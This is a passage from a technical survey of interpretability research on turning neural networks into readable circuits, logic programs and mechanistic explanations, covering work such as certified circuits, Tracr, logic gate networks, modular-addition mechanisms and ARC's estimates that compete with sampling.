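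The conjecture is also only that an explanation exists, so it could be true even if explanations are hard to find. Someone could design a circuit with property P and then disguise it. The designer would have a short explanation, made up of the original design and a record of how it was disguised, and V could check this by repeating the disguise and comparing the results. Anyone without that record might never find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's more recent work has a more concrete aim. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this aim as producing mechanistic estimates that outperform random sampling.

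### Guarantees for narrower questions

Researchers can already prove weaker guarantees about circuits. Hadad and colleagues proved that a circuit agrees with its network near particular images. They took three images at a time and allowed every pixel to change by a small amount. A circuit passed if its score for the correct answer stayed within a set tolerance of the network's score under all such changes. To test a circuit, they joined it to the full network so that both received the same input, and used a verification program to bound the difference between the outputs. They deleted parts one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the circuit still passed.

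For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an ordinary test on the three images alone. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but took far longer to find:

| Task | Parts in the network | Average size, ordinary test | Average size, certified | Ordinary circuits that passed verification | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
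| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The ordinary test averaged less than a third of a second in every case. Most of its circuits failed somewhere in the surrounding region, which is a serious reason to doubt circuits that researchers have checked only on samples.

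The certified-circuit results for handwritten digits use ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.05, the circuits contained 29 of the 31 neurons on average, so the explanation was almost the entire network, even though the region was only a small neighbourhood of three images. Verification is also intractable in general, and current tools cannot handle the largest models.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, worked with larger networks by guaranteeing something else. Discovery methods choose a circuit from a set of examples, and replacing a few examples can change the result. Anani and colleagues delete each example at random with probability p, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if it is reliably chosen in more than a fraction τ of the runs. The decision to keep it is then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to survive any r additions,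 deletions or replacements of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

They applied this to three image classifiers, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 (3,840 components) and ViT-B/16 (9,216 components), and to the language model GPT-2 Small (32,491 connections). Because they could reuse the scores for each image, 1,000 runs on ResNet-101 took 2.4 times as long as one.

The image classifier experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images. For one language task it covers 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, but this required p = 0.99, so each run used about one prompt on average.

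Stability also does not guarantee faithfulness, since a method that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits kept about a third of ResNet-101's components and classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 78% for the full network. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, they reached 94%, compared with the full network's 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that certification removes misleading components. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The circuits also do not explain why the full network misclassifies 93% of the second set, since they classify nearly all of those photographs correctly.

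## Networks built as logic or converted into it

Searching a finished network for a readable circuit can be intractable, so some researchers instead write the logic first and build a network from it, or restrict training so that it can produce only logic. Others start from a finished network and fit a circuit to replace it.

### Programs compiled into transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences with one value per token. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as a feedforward layer does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together correspond to an attention head. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. For each position, "aggregate" then averages the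 values at the positions paired with it.

This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. It reserves separate dimensions for each variable, so variables never overlap. For this program, the transformer keeps 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold is_x and the fraction. On the text "x a c x", the network works as follows:

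1. The input layer writes down each token's identity and position.
2. A feedforward layer looks up whether each token is "x" and writes 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. An attention head gives a score of 100 to every position up to the current one and 0 to later positions. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the earlier positions share the attention equally and the later ones get practically none. At the third token, the head averages 1, 0 and 0. Its outputs at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

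Counting takes an extra step, because attention can only average. To count w selected tokens, a head attends equally to them and to a marker at the start of the text. It reads 1 from the marker and 0 from each token, so the average is 1/(1 + w), which a feedforward layer converts to w. A four-line program uses such counts to sort a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and a second head moves it there.

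Compiled networks, like McCulloch and Pitts's nets, are readable because somebody wrote the logic first. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model by hand in RASP, since nobody can do so in any programming language.

A network can be trained to follow a known program if it gets enough guidance. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a counting task, showing it the attention patterns of their RASP solution as well as the right answers. It reached 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns similar to the solution's. But training can also move a network away from the program it started with. Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, training the compression to preserve every layer's output as well as the final answer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between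 its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. It apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each position.

### Transformers trained to be programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so that any result of training could be translated into Python. Each variable has its own dimensions, each attention head copies from a single position, and each feedforward layer is a lookup table. During training, the network holds probabilities over the possible choices, such as which variable a head reads. Afterwards, a converter keeps the most probable choices and translates the resulting network into a program that behaves identically.

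The programs scored above 99% on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting up to eight tokens. On the hardest versions, with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they scored more than 50 percentage points below ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame optimisation, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program of the same form, but training did not find it.

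One learned sorting program has about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final classifier. Its first attention head attends to a 1 for early output positions and to a 4 for late ones. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 in the first or second place. The program combines many heuristics like this, which work on short lists, but it contains no general sorting method. It describes the network exactly, so a reader who wants to know how the network sorts has to follow these heuristics.

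Friedman and colleagues themselves question whether larger programs would be easier to understand than ordinary transformers. They suggest reading a complex program as a collection of separate functions that each make sense alone. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues this work with programs extracted from a "Discrete Transformer".

### Training a network of gates

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trained networks whose neurons are two-input logic gates. There are 16 possible gates, and gradient descent cannot choose among them directly because a gate's output jumps between 0 and 1. Petersen and colleagues therefore used smooth versions that accept any number from 0 to 1. AND becomes xy, OR becomes x + y − xy, and XOR becomes x + y − 2xy. During training, each neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16:

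f(x, y) = p₁B₁(x, y) + … + p₁₆B₁₆(x, y)

The weights pᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts them, and each neuron then keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

This last step can change the network's answers. Suppose a neuron has 70% of its weight on AND and 30% on XOR. For inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 0.3 during training, but the final AND gate outputs 0. Deep networks are also hard to train. For any pair of inputs, half of the 16 gates output 1, so a neuron that weights them all equally always outputs 0.5 and sends no gradient back to its inputs. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that adding layers still harmed accuracy in earlier methods. They trace the problems to how those methods parametrise a gate, and use a quarter as many parameters per gate.

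The original networks also had random wiring that training could not change. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of a neuron's 16 candidates its own pair of inputs as well as its own gate. Once a candidate has at least 95% of the weight and the neuron has settled, the method keeps that candidate and replaces the other 15 with new random ones. It also fixes the gates of some layers before others, so that later layers can adapt to exact 0s and 1s.

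For image recognition, *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) introduced small trees of gates that slide across the picture. Wang and colleagues replaced each tree with a single gate. They compared several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

| Network | Accuracy | Gates after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Random wiring, small | 52.8% | 27,000 |
| Random wiring, large | 62.6% | 780,000 |
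| Trees of gates, medium | 71.4% | 3,660,000 |
| Learned wiring and single gates, small | 65.6% | 161,000 |
| Learned wiring and single gates, large | 72.1% | 1,090,000 |

The main attraction is speed. On a chip with reconfigurable logic, one of Wang and colleagues' networks classified handwritten digits with 99.38% accuracy, taking 6.48 nanoseconds per digit.

### Reading 161,000 gates

Gate networks are easier to read in some ways, because every gate has a known truth table and at most two inputs, and nobody has to decide which small weights to ignore. If the network is tiny, this is enough to understand it completely. For example, one network of six gates, one of them redundant, draws a checkerboard in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update by the same local rule.

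The small network with learned wiring would take about 45 hours to read at one gate per second. Most entries would be something like "gate 80,412 is on when gate 61,007 is on and gate 58,330 is off", which explains nothing until the reader works out what the other two gates detect. A gate ten layers deep can depend on as many as 1,024 inputs. To understand the network, a reader would have to find groups of gates that do a recognisable job together, as the gates of an adder do, and ordinary training of these networks doesn't encourage such groups.

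So understanding a gate network takes much the same search as understanding an ordinary network. The proof that checking a sufficient reason is intractable also applies to gate networks, since it already models neurons as logic gates. Software that simplifies or verifies logic is easier to use on gate networks, because no rounding is involved. Sparse wiring doesn't require gates, since researchers have also trained transformers in which most weights are zero.

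### Constraints that force simple logic

In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) force each neuron to depend on only a few inputs. All values in their networks are −1 or 1, and a neuron outputs the sign of its weighted sum. They fix the sum of a neuron's squared weights at m, the number of inputs, and require the weighted sum to stay at least √(m/3) away from zero on every training example.

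To see why this produces simple gates, suppose a neuron has k nonzero weights, all of equal size. Each must then have size √(m/k). If k is odd, the weighted sum can come no closer to zero than the size of one weight, so the requirement rules out k = 5 and above. With k = 3, the neuron is a majority gate, which becomes AND or OR if one input is constant. With k = 1, it copies or negates its input. Elser and Lal prove the general version for unequal weights, provided that the neuron receives every combination of its relevant inputs during training.

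Their training method searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, instead of minimising a loss. It gives every neuron a separate copy of its weights for each training example. One operation adjusts the copies so that each neuron satisfies its own constraint, and another makes the copies agree and matches each neuron's output to the inputs it feeds. The algorithm repeatedly combines the two operations until both sets of conditions hold.

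Given the multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 3, the method found a circuit with eight ANDs, one OR and three NOTs. An exhaustive search found that the smallest possible circuit has only one fewer two-input gate. A reader can see in the circuit that the last bit of the product is the AND of the factors' last bits, which means a product is odd only when both factors are.

Elser and Lal also generated data from random five-layer logic circuits on 32 bits. With 256 examples, accuracy on new inputs seemed to be approaching 100%, while a baseline trained by gradient descent showed no sign of doing so. But the data came from exactly the kind of circuit that the method looks for. On images of handwritten 4s, the constraints had no exact solution. The best approximation, built from 16 typical 4s, matched 81.0% of the pixels, slightly less than the 82.6% matched by a standard clustering algorithm.

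Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, learn the circuit first and then build the network from it. Given part of a truth table, their algorithm picks the few input bits that most affect the current errors. A standard program for simplifying logic then finds a compact formula for those errors, and an XOR gate flips the circuit's answer wherever the formula is true. The algorithm repeats this with a new choice of bits. Finally, it translates each gate into a small group of ReLU neurons. For instance, this expression computes XOR exactly when x and y are 0 or 1:

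ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

The resulting certificate describes what each group of neurons computes but doesn't assign meanings to single neurons. It is certain to be true, but only because the network is a copy of a circuit that someone could have run directly. It doesn't cover whether the circuit is right about the task, which depends on a separate statistical guarantee with its own conditions. In experiments on synthetic functions, these networks beat ordinary ones of the same depth and width in several settings with little data and lost in others.

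### Replacing a trained network with rules

Researchers have tried to turn trained networks into rules since at least the 1990s. In 1995, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced TREPAN, which runs a trained network on many inputs and builds a decision tree that imitates its outputs. DeepRED (2016) describes each layer of a small network by rules about the layer below. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) trains logic networks to imitate ordinary neural networks.

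Attention is harder to convert into logic than a feedforward layer because it multiplies activations by each other, while a feedforward layer multiplies them only by fixed weights. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first conversion of every block of a pretrained attention network into logic. They converted the six-block DistilGPT2 and the twelve-block BERT after fine-tuning both to sort tweets into four emotions.

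In the circuit, each token has one of a limited set of states at each stage, in place of a long list of numbers. A block updates the states in three steps:

1. Each attention head assigns short codes to the current token and to the tokens it might attend to. A table with a few hundred entries gives an integer score for each pair of codes, which replaces the multiplication.
2. The head selects some tokens. With "order selection", it takes every token whose score is close to the best. With "rule selection", a learned rule decides from the codes and positions.
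3. Rules such as "if head 8 selects a token in state s and head 4 selects none in state t, move to state u" give each token its next state.

After the last block, the true conditions cast integer votes for the four emotions, and the highest total wins.

An exact gate-by-gate translation would need thousands of gates per weight. Li and colleagues get a much smaller circuit by dropping distinctions. They write each step as a truth table and search for the shortest OR of ANDs that fits it. Input combinations that never occur in the data can have either output, which often allows a shorter formula. For tables with many inputs, the search also tolerates some errors.

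Li and colleagues convert the network one block at a time, from the output back to the input. They replace each block with logic and freeze it, then retrain the ordinary blocks below to work with it. They train the circuits only on training tweets that the original network classified correctly, so that a small circuit does not use its capacity to copy mistakes.

For comparison, they fitted a bag of word pieces, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word piece in the tweet and ignores order. The results on 1,421 test tweets are:

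| Classifier | DistilGPT2: correct | DistilGPT2: same answer as network | BERT: correct | BERT: same answer as network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Circuit, order selection | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit, rule selection | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Bag of word pieces | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

### How much of the network is in the circuit?

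A classifier made entirely of logic can therefore do this task better than a bag of word pieces, at least with order selection. The evidence that it explains how DistilGPT2 or BERT did the task is much weaker.

The share of correct answers is a weak measure of how well a circuit imitates its network. The network's answer matched the human label on every tweet used to fit the circuit, so the final answers in the training data could not show whether the circuit was imitating the network or simply learning the task. Agreement with the network is a better measure. The order-selection circuits disagreed with their networks on about three tweets in ten, and they agreed only four to six percentage points more often than the bag of word pieces did.

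Retraining further weakens the connection between the circuit and the original network. By the time Li and colleagues converted DistilGPT2's first block, they had retrained it five times to suit the circuit above it. With one to three blocks converted, the hybrid was slightly more accurate than the original network (75.2% to 75.7%, in one run), but its agreement with that network had already fallen to between 82% and 91%.

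The best evidence that the circuits keep some of their networks' behavior comes from 2,000 tweets collected for other tasks. The DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection agreed with its network on 62.1% of them, compared with 42.8% for the bag of word pieces. For BERT, the figures were 59.1% and 46.3%. The circuits evidently capture some of what the networks do on unfamiliar text, though they still differ on about four tweets in ten. All these measures compare only final answers. A test of the mechanism would change an internal state of the circuit and check whether the corresponding change in the original network had the same effect, but after so much retraining it isn't clear which change would correspond.

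The circuit is also large. The DistilGPT2 version with order selection contains about 240,000 literals (conditions or their negations), plus an input table of 47 million bits that assigns a first state and code to every token at every position. People can still trace a single decision. For the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, the circuit's output was "sadness". Li and colleagues traced two of the three strongest votes back to the emoji, whose state depended on heads that had selected "cry" and "exhausted". The state for "cry" also covers "miss" and fragments of "depression" and "anxiety", so its meaning is fairly natural.

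But 73 conditions voted on that tweet, and sadness scored 1,909 units higher than joy. The three strongest votes account for 471 of those units, or about a quarter.

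## Small trained networks taken apart in full

Reverse engineering is most likely to succeed when the network is small, its task is an exact mathematical rule, and researchers can test every possible input. The standard example is a transformer that learned modular addition.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, so the answer is 17. The numbers 0 to 112 form 12,769 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon fitted those perfectly but kept failing on the others. It answered nearly all of the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

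The network uses trigonometry, whereas an engineer would add the numbers in binary and subtract 113 if the total reached 113. The numbers can be spaced evenly around a circle, with a at angle wa, where w = 2π/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn subtracts 113. This also works with w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is any whole number from 1 to 112. The order of the numbers around the circle depends on k.

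For each input, the network stores the cosine and sine of its angle. It combines them using the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This value is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The first two identities multiply one input's values by the other's, which requires the nonlinear operations in the attention and feedforward layers. In the third, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, so the output weights can supply them.

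The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is the angle of 17. But 9 and 25 are each only 3.2° from 17, so they score 0.998, almost as much as 17. Adding the scores from all five frequencies with equal weights gives 17 a total of 5, while 9 and 25 get only 1.4 each. The next highest totals after 17 are 2.6, for 1 and 33.

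A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Ablations give stronger evidence for the account. If it is right, only ten directions in the feedforward layer should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only these ten halved the loss, while removing them made the network do worse than uniform guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs also hurt performance, but removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts that the account leaves out were mostly noise.

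*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues found the products in the feedforward layer without explaining how its ReLU neurons compute them. It proposes that the neurons perform numerical integration, in which a sum of many neurons' outputs approximates an integral.

Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed harder to understand because they appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the usual ordering of the numbers, which makes a compact mechanism look complicated. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. Once researchers reorder the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding exponents.

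### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn a different method. They called the method above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it starts by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

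The second factor points in the direction of half the sum. The first factor can be negative, which would reverse that direction, so the network needs an operation that ignores the sign. Absolute values do this, and ReLUs can compute them. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, they also double the angle, and the score for answer c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, which the clock's score lacks, makes the pizza unreliable when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums, 8 and 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite each other.

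Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network that added modulo 59 and gave all tokens equal attention. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy and all three gave 91%. Networks with ordinary attention behaved like clocks. When they gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so.

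Many networks may use neither method. Only 34% of one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left analysis of the other networks for future work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows down the answer roughly as a remainder would. For 70 + 60 modulo 113, frequency 14 gives high scores to 17 and to numbers a few steps of 8 away, such as 1, 9, 25 and 33. Other frequencies give high scores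 to other sets, and only 17 scores highly in all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that about log n randomly chosen frequencies are enough for addition modulo n, assuming that every neuron follows a single wave, and the number of frequencies they found in trained networks grew at this rate.

Whether two networks use "the same" algorithm thus depends on how detailed the description is. The shared description would help someone predict how many frequencies a network needs. But someone who wanted to change how a network combines its two inputs would have to know whether it multiplies or averages them.

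### Three accounts of one network

Shuffles of five objects can also be combined in pairs, though the result depends on which shuffle comes first. The 120 shuffles form 14,400 ordered pairs. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a network trains on 40% of the pairs and must predict the results for the other 8,640.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks generalise the rotation method. On their account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

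Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from a one-dimensional case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They found neurons that answer simpler questions, such as whether the combined shuffle moves an object from position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves the object from position 5 to some position m. The second shuffle brings an object to position 1 from some position m′. The combined shuffle makes the move exactly when m = m′. To check this, a neuron adds two numbers:

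| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if m is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if m′ is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if the positions match. The answers to the 25 questions of this kind identify the combined shuffle. The sets of shuffles that give the same answer are called cosets in group theory, so Stander and colleagues named these mechanisms coset circuits.

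They then tested predictions specific to this account. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers should stop them from cancelling the other's, and accuracy fell to 0% when they tried it. Reversing both should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. A ReLU loses information because it outputs zero for every negative sum, so replacing it with an absolute value should help. This change lowered the loss, even though the network had never trained with absolute values.

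In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, although these tests had looked convincing. The network's weights contain small sets of vectors, and the matrices from the first account rearrange the vectors within each set. For shuffles of five objects, one set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each shuffle permutes them. This explains why one group of researchers saw matrices and the other saw cosets. It also shows that an account can pass well-designed causal tests and still be incomplete.

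### A transformer that evaluates formulas

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) takes apart a two-layer transformer that solves a logical problem, 2-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a formula can be satisfied, where the formula is an AND of clauses and each clause is an OR of two variables or their negations. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer answered 99.76% of new ones correctly.

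The first layer parses the formula. Its attention patterns show that the second variable in each clause attends mainly to itself and to the first, so the second variable's position can store the whole clause.

The second layer evaluates the clauses. Its attention heads read the stored clauses, but their patterns don't show what happens next, so Palumbo and colleagues examined the feedforward neurons. Only 34 of the 512 had a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". For each formula, the researchers checked which of the 32 possible assignments to the five variables satisfied it, and they trained decision trees to predict from this when each neuron would be active. Most neurons respond to several assignments. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable", so the last step is close to an OR.

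The network therefore works roughly by filling in a truth table and looking for a row that ends in 1. Efficient algorithms for 2-SAT exist, but this method is enough for a table of only 32 rows. With 30 variables, it would need over a billion rows. This mechanism is close to a logic circuit, but the one for modular addition consists of waves, which a researcher looking only for gates would have missed.

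Palumbo and colleagues also set out four axioms for checking such an interpretation. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into matching steps, with rules for translating between the network's activations and the algorithm's readable states. Two axioms require the algorithm's states to match those translated from the network's activations, one when the algorithm runs from the original input and the other when each step starts from the network's previous state. The other two require the network's answer to stay the same when the algorithm's output replaces the network's, one for all steps up to a given point and the other for a single step.

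They tried two versions of the evaluation step. One used the decision trees, and the other simply listed the assignments that activate each neuron. The error rates below are upper limits at 95% confidence:

| Step | States differ, running from the input | Answer changes after replacing all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluation, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Evaluation, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

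The simple lists predict the network's answers better but its internal states worse, so checking only the answers would have favored the less faithful description. The 18.2% is less bad than it looks, since a single mismatch among 34 neurons counts as an error. However, the replacement test was lenient because it set every active neuron to 2, although a neuron counted as active from 0.5 upwards. Without this boost, the decision-tree version changed 25% of the answers, so the strength of the activations matters, and an on-or-off description loses some of that information.

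Palumbo and colleagues applied the same axioms to the modular-addition network. When they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal, the published interpretation matched the network perfectly on their test data. When they compared states rounded to one decimal place, the second step failed completely. The algorithm describes what matters for the answer, but not everything the network computes.

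### Explanations as proofs

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it can be used to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation into a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and they prove that the bound is always valid. Running the network on every input also gives such a bound, but it is slow and requires no understanding. A good explanation should give a nearly equal bound with far less computation.

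Researchers tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copy what they attend to. For example, given 62, 62, 62 and 63, they put about 53% of their attention on the 63.

Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the true accuracy, 99.9% on average. A proof that treats attention and copying separately takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that uses more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations, but its guarantee drops to 70.2%. The explanation is only approximately true, and a proof must assume that everything it leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. The network's deviations from the explanation are small and hardly matter when it runs,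 but their worst cases add up from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

Wu and colleagues used the same kind of proof to compare the accounts of the shuffle networks. The proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier accounts. Their own account gave a weaker guarantee for the remaining networks, although all the networks had the same architecture and task.

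### Estimates that compete with sampling

An estimate only has to be close, so it need not allow for the worst case as a guarantee must. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether explanations exist, now judges an explanation by the mechanistic estimate it yields. The estimate should predict the network's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This standard is hard to meet because sampling takes little computation. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random inputs are enough to measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

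ARC also uses a stricter measure called surprise accounting, which is counted in bits. An explanation adds bits to the total whenever it relies on a fact about the weights that would be unlikely by chance, and any accuracy it leaves unexplained adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of test networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that its researchers "more-or-less fully understand" has 32. Size alone doesn't make a network hard to understand, since Nanda and colleagues worked out how a modular-addition transformer with about 227,000 parameters works. That network was easier to understand because modular addition has a circular symmetry that organises most of the weights, and because they did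 not have to derive the network's accuracy from those weights.

The task ARC has studied longest is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The network is recurrent, so it reads one number x at a time and updates its hidden neurons h:

h_new = ReLU(W h + v x)

After the last number, output weights turn h into a score for each position. With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one, and two hidden neurons are enough. ARC's idealised version of the trained network has

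v = (1, −1) and W = ((−1, 1), (1, −1))

After the network reads x₀ and x₁, its neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). If the inputs are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, which gives the first position the higher score. Swapping the inputs swaps these values, so the second position gets the higher score.

The trained version has 10 parameters and doesn't quite match this ideal. For some inputs, it multiplies x₀ and x₁ by numbers that differ by about one part in 2¹¹. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as precisely. The explanation takes about 40 bits, 22 of which come from the multipliers being nearly equal.

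The network for three numbers has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and its estimate roughly matched the one from sampling.

With ten numbers, 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, ARC got stuck. The network is right 95.3% of the time, and some of its neurons have clear roles. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't:

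| Number read | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three other neurons track similar quantities, and two of these track the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time, but most of those neurons have no known counterpart in the trained network. The other 11 trained neurons are mostly densely connected, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as more neurons are included. ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an adequate estimate, and it invited others to find one that matches sampling. An entry must also work when noise changes the weights, so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

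Several readers took up the challenge in 2026. One found that simple formulas fit four of the neurons well, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that almost every ablation badly damaged accuracy, so no small group of neurons computes the answer alone. This reader also found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the spiral's phase encodes the position of the second-largest number. A small offset distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from lists where it comes second.

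ARC replied that an estimate would have to deduce such patterns from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. The second reader then worked out which ReLUs are active after each large input. Once the active ReLUs are fixed, the rest of the computation is linear and one matrix can describe it, but each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions needs its own. Neither reader reported an estimate that matched sampling.

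## Predicting which algorithm training will find

In all of these cases, researchers worked out the mechanism after training had finished. A first-principles theory would let them predict it before training. Theorists can do this for a few small tasks. For others, they can predict only less specific things, such as how long training will take or what the network will learn first.

### A short formula that is slow to learn

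In the sparse parity problem, each input is a string of n random bits, and the label is the parity of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. Three XOR gates are enough to compute the parity of four bits, and it takes little data to identify the right four. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, and each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 20 examples usually leave only the right one.

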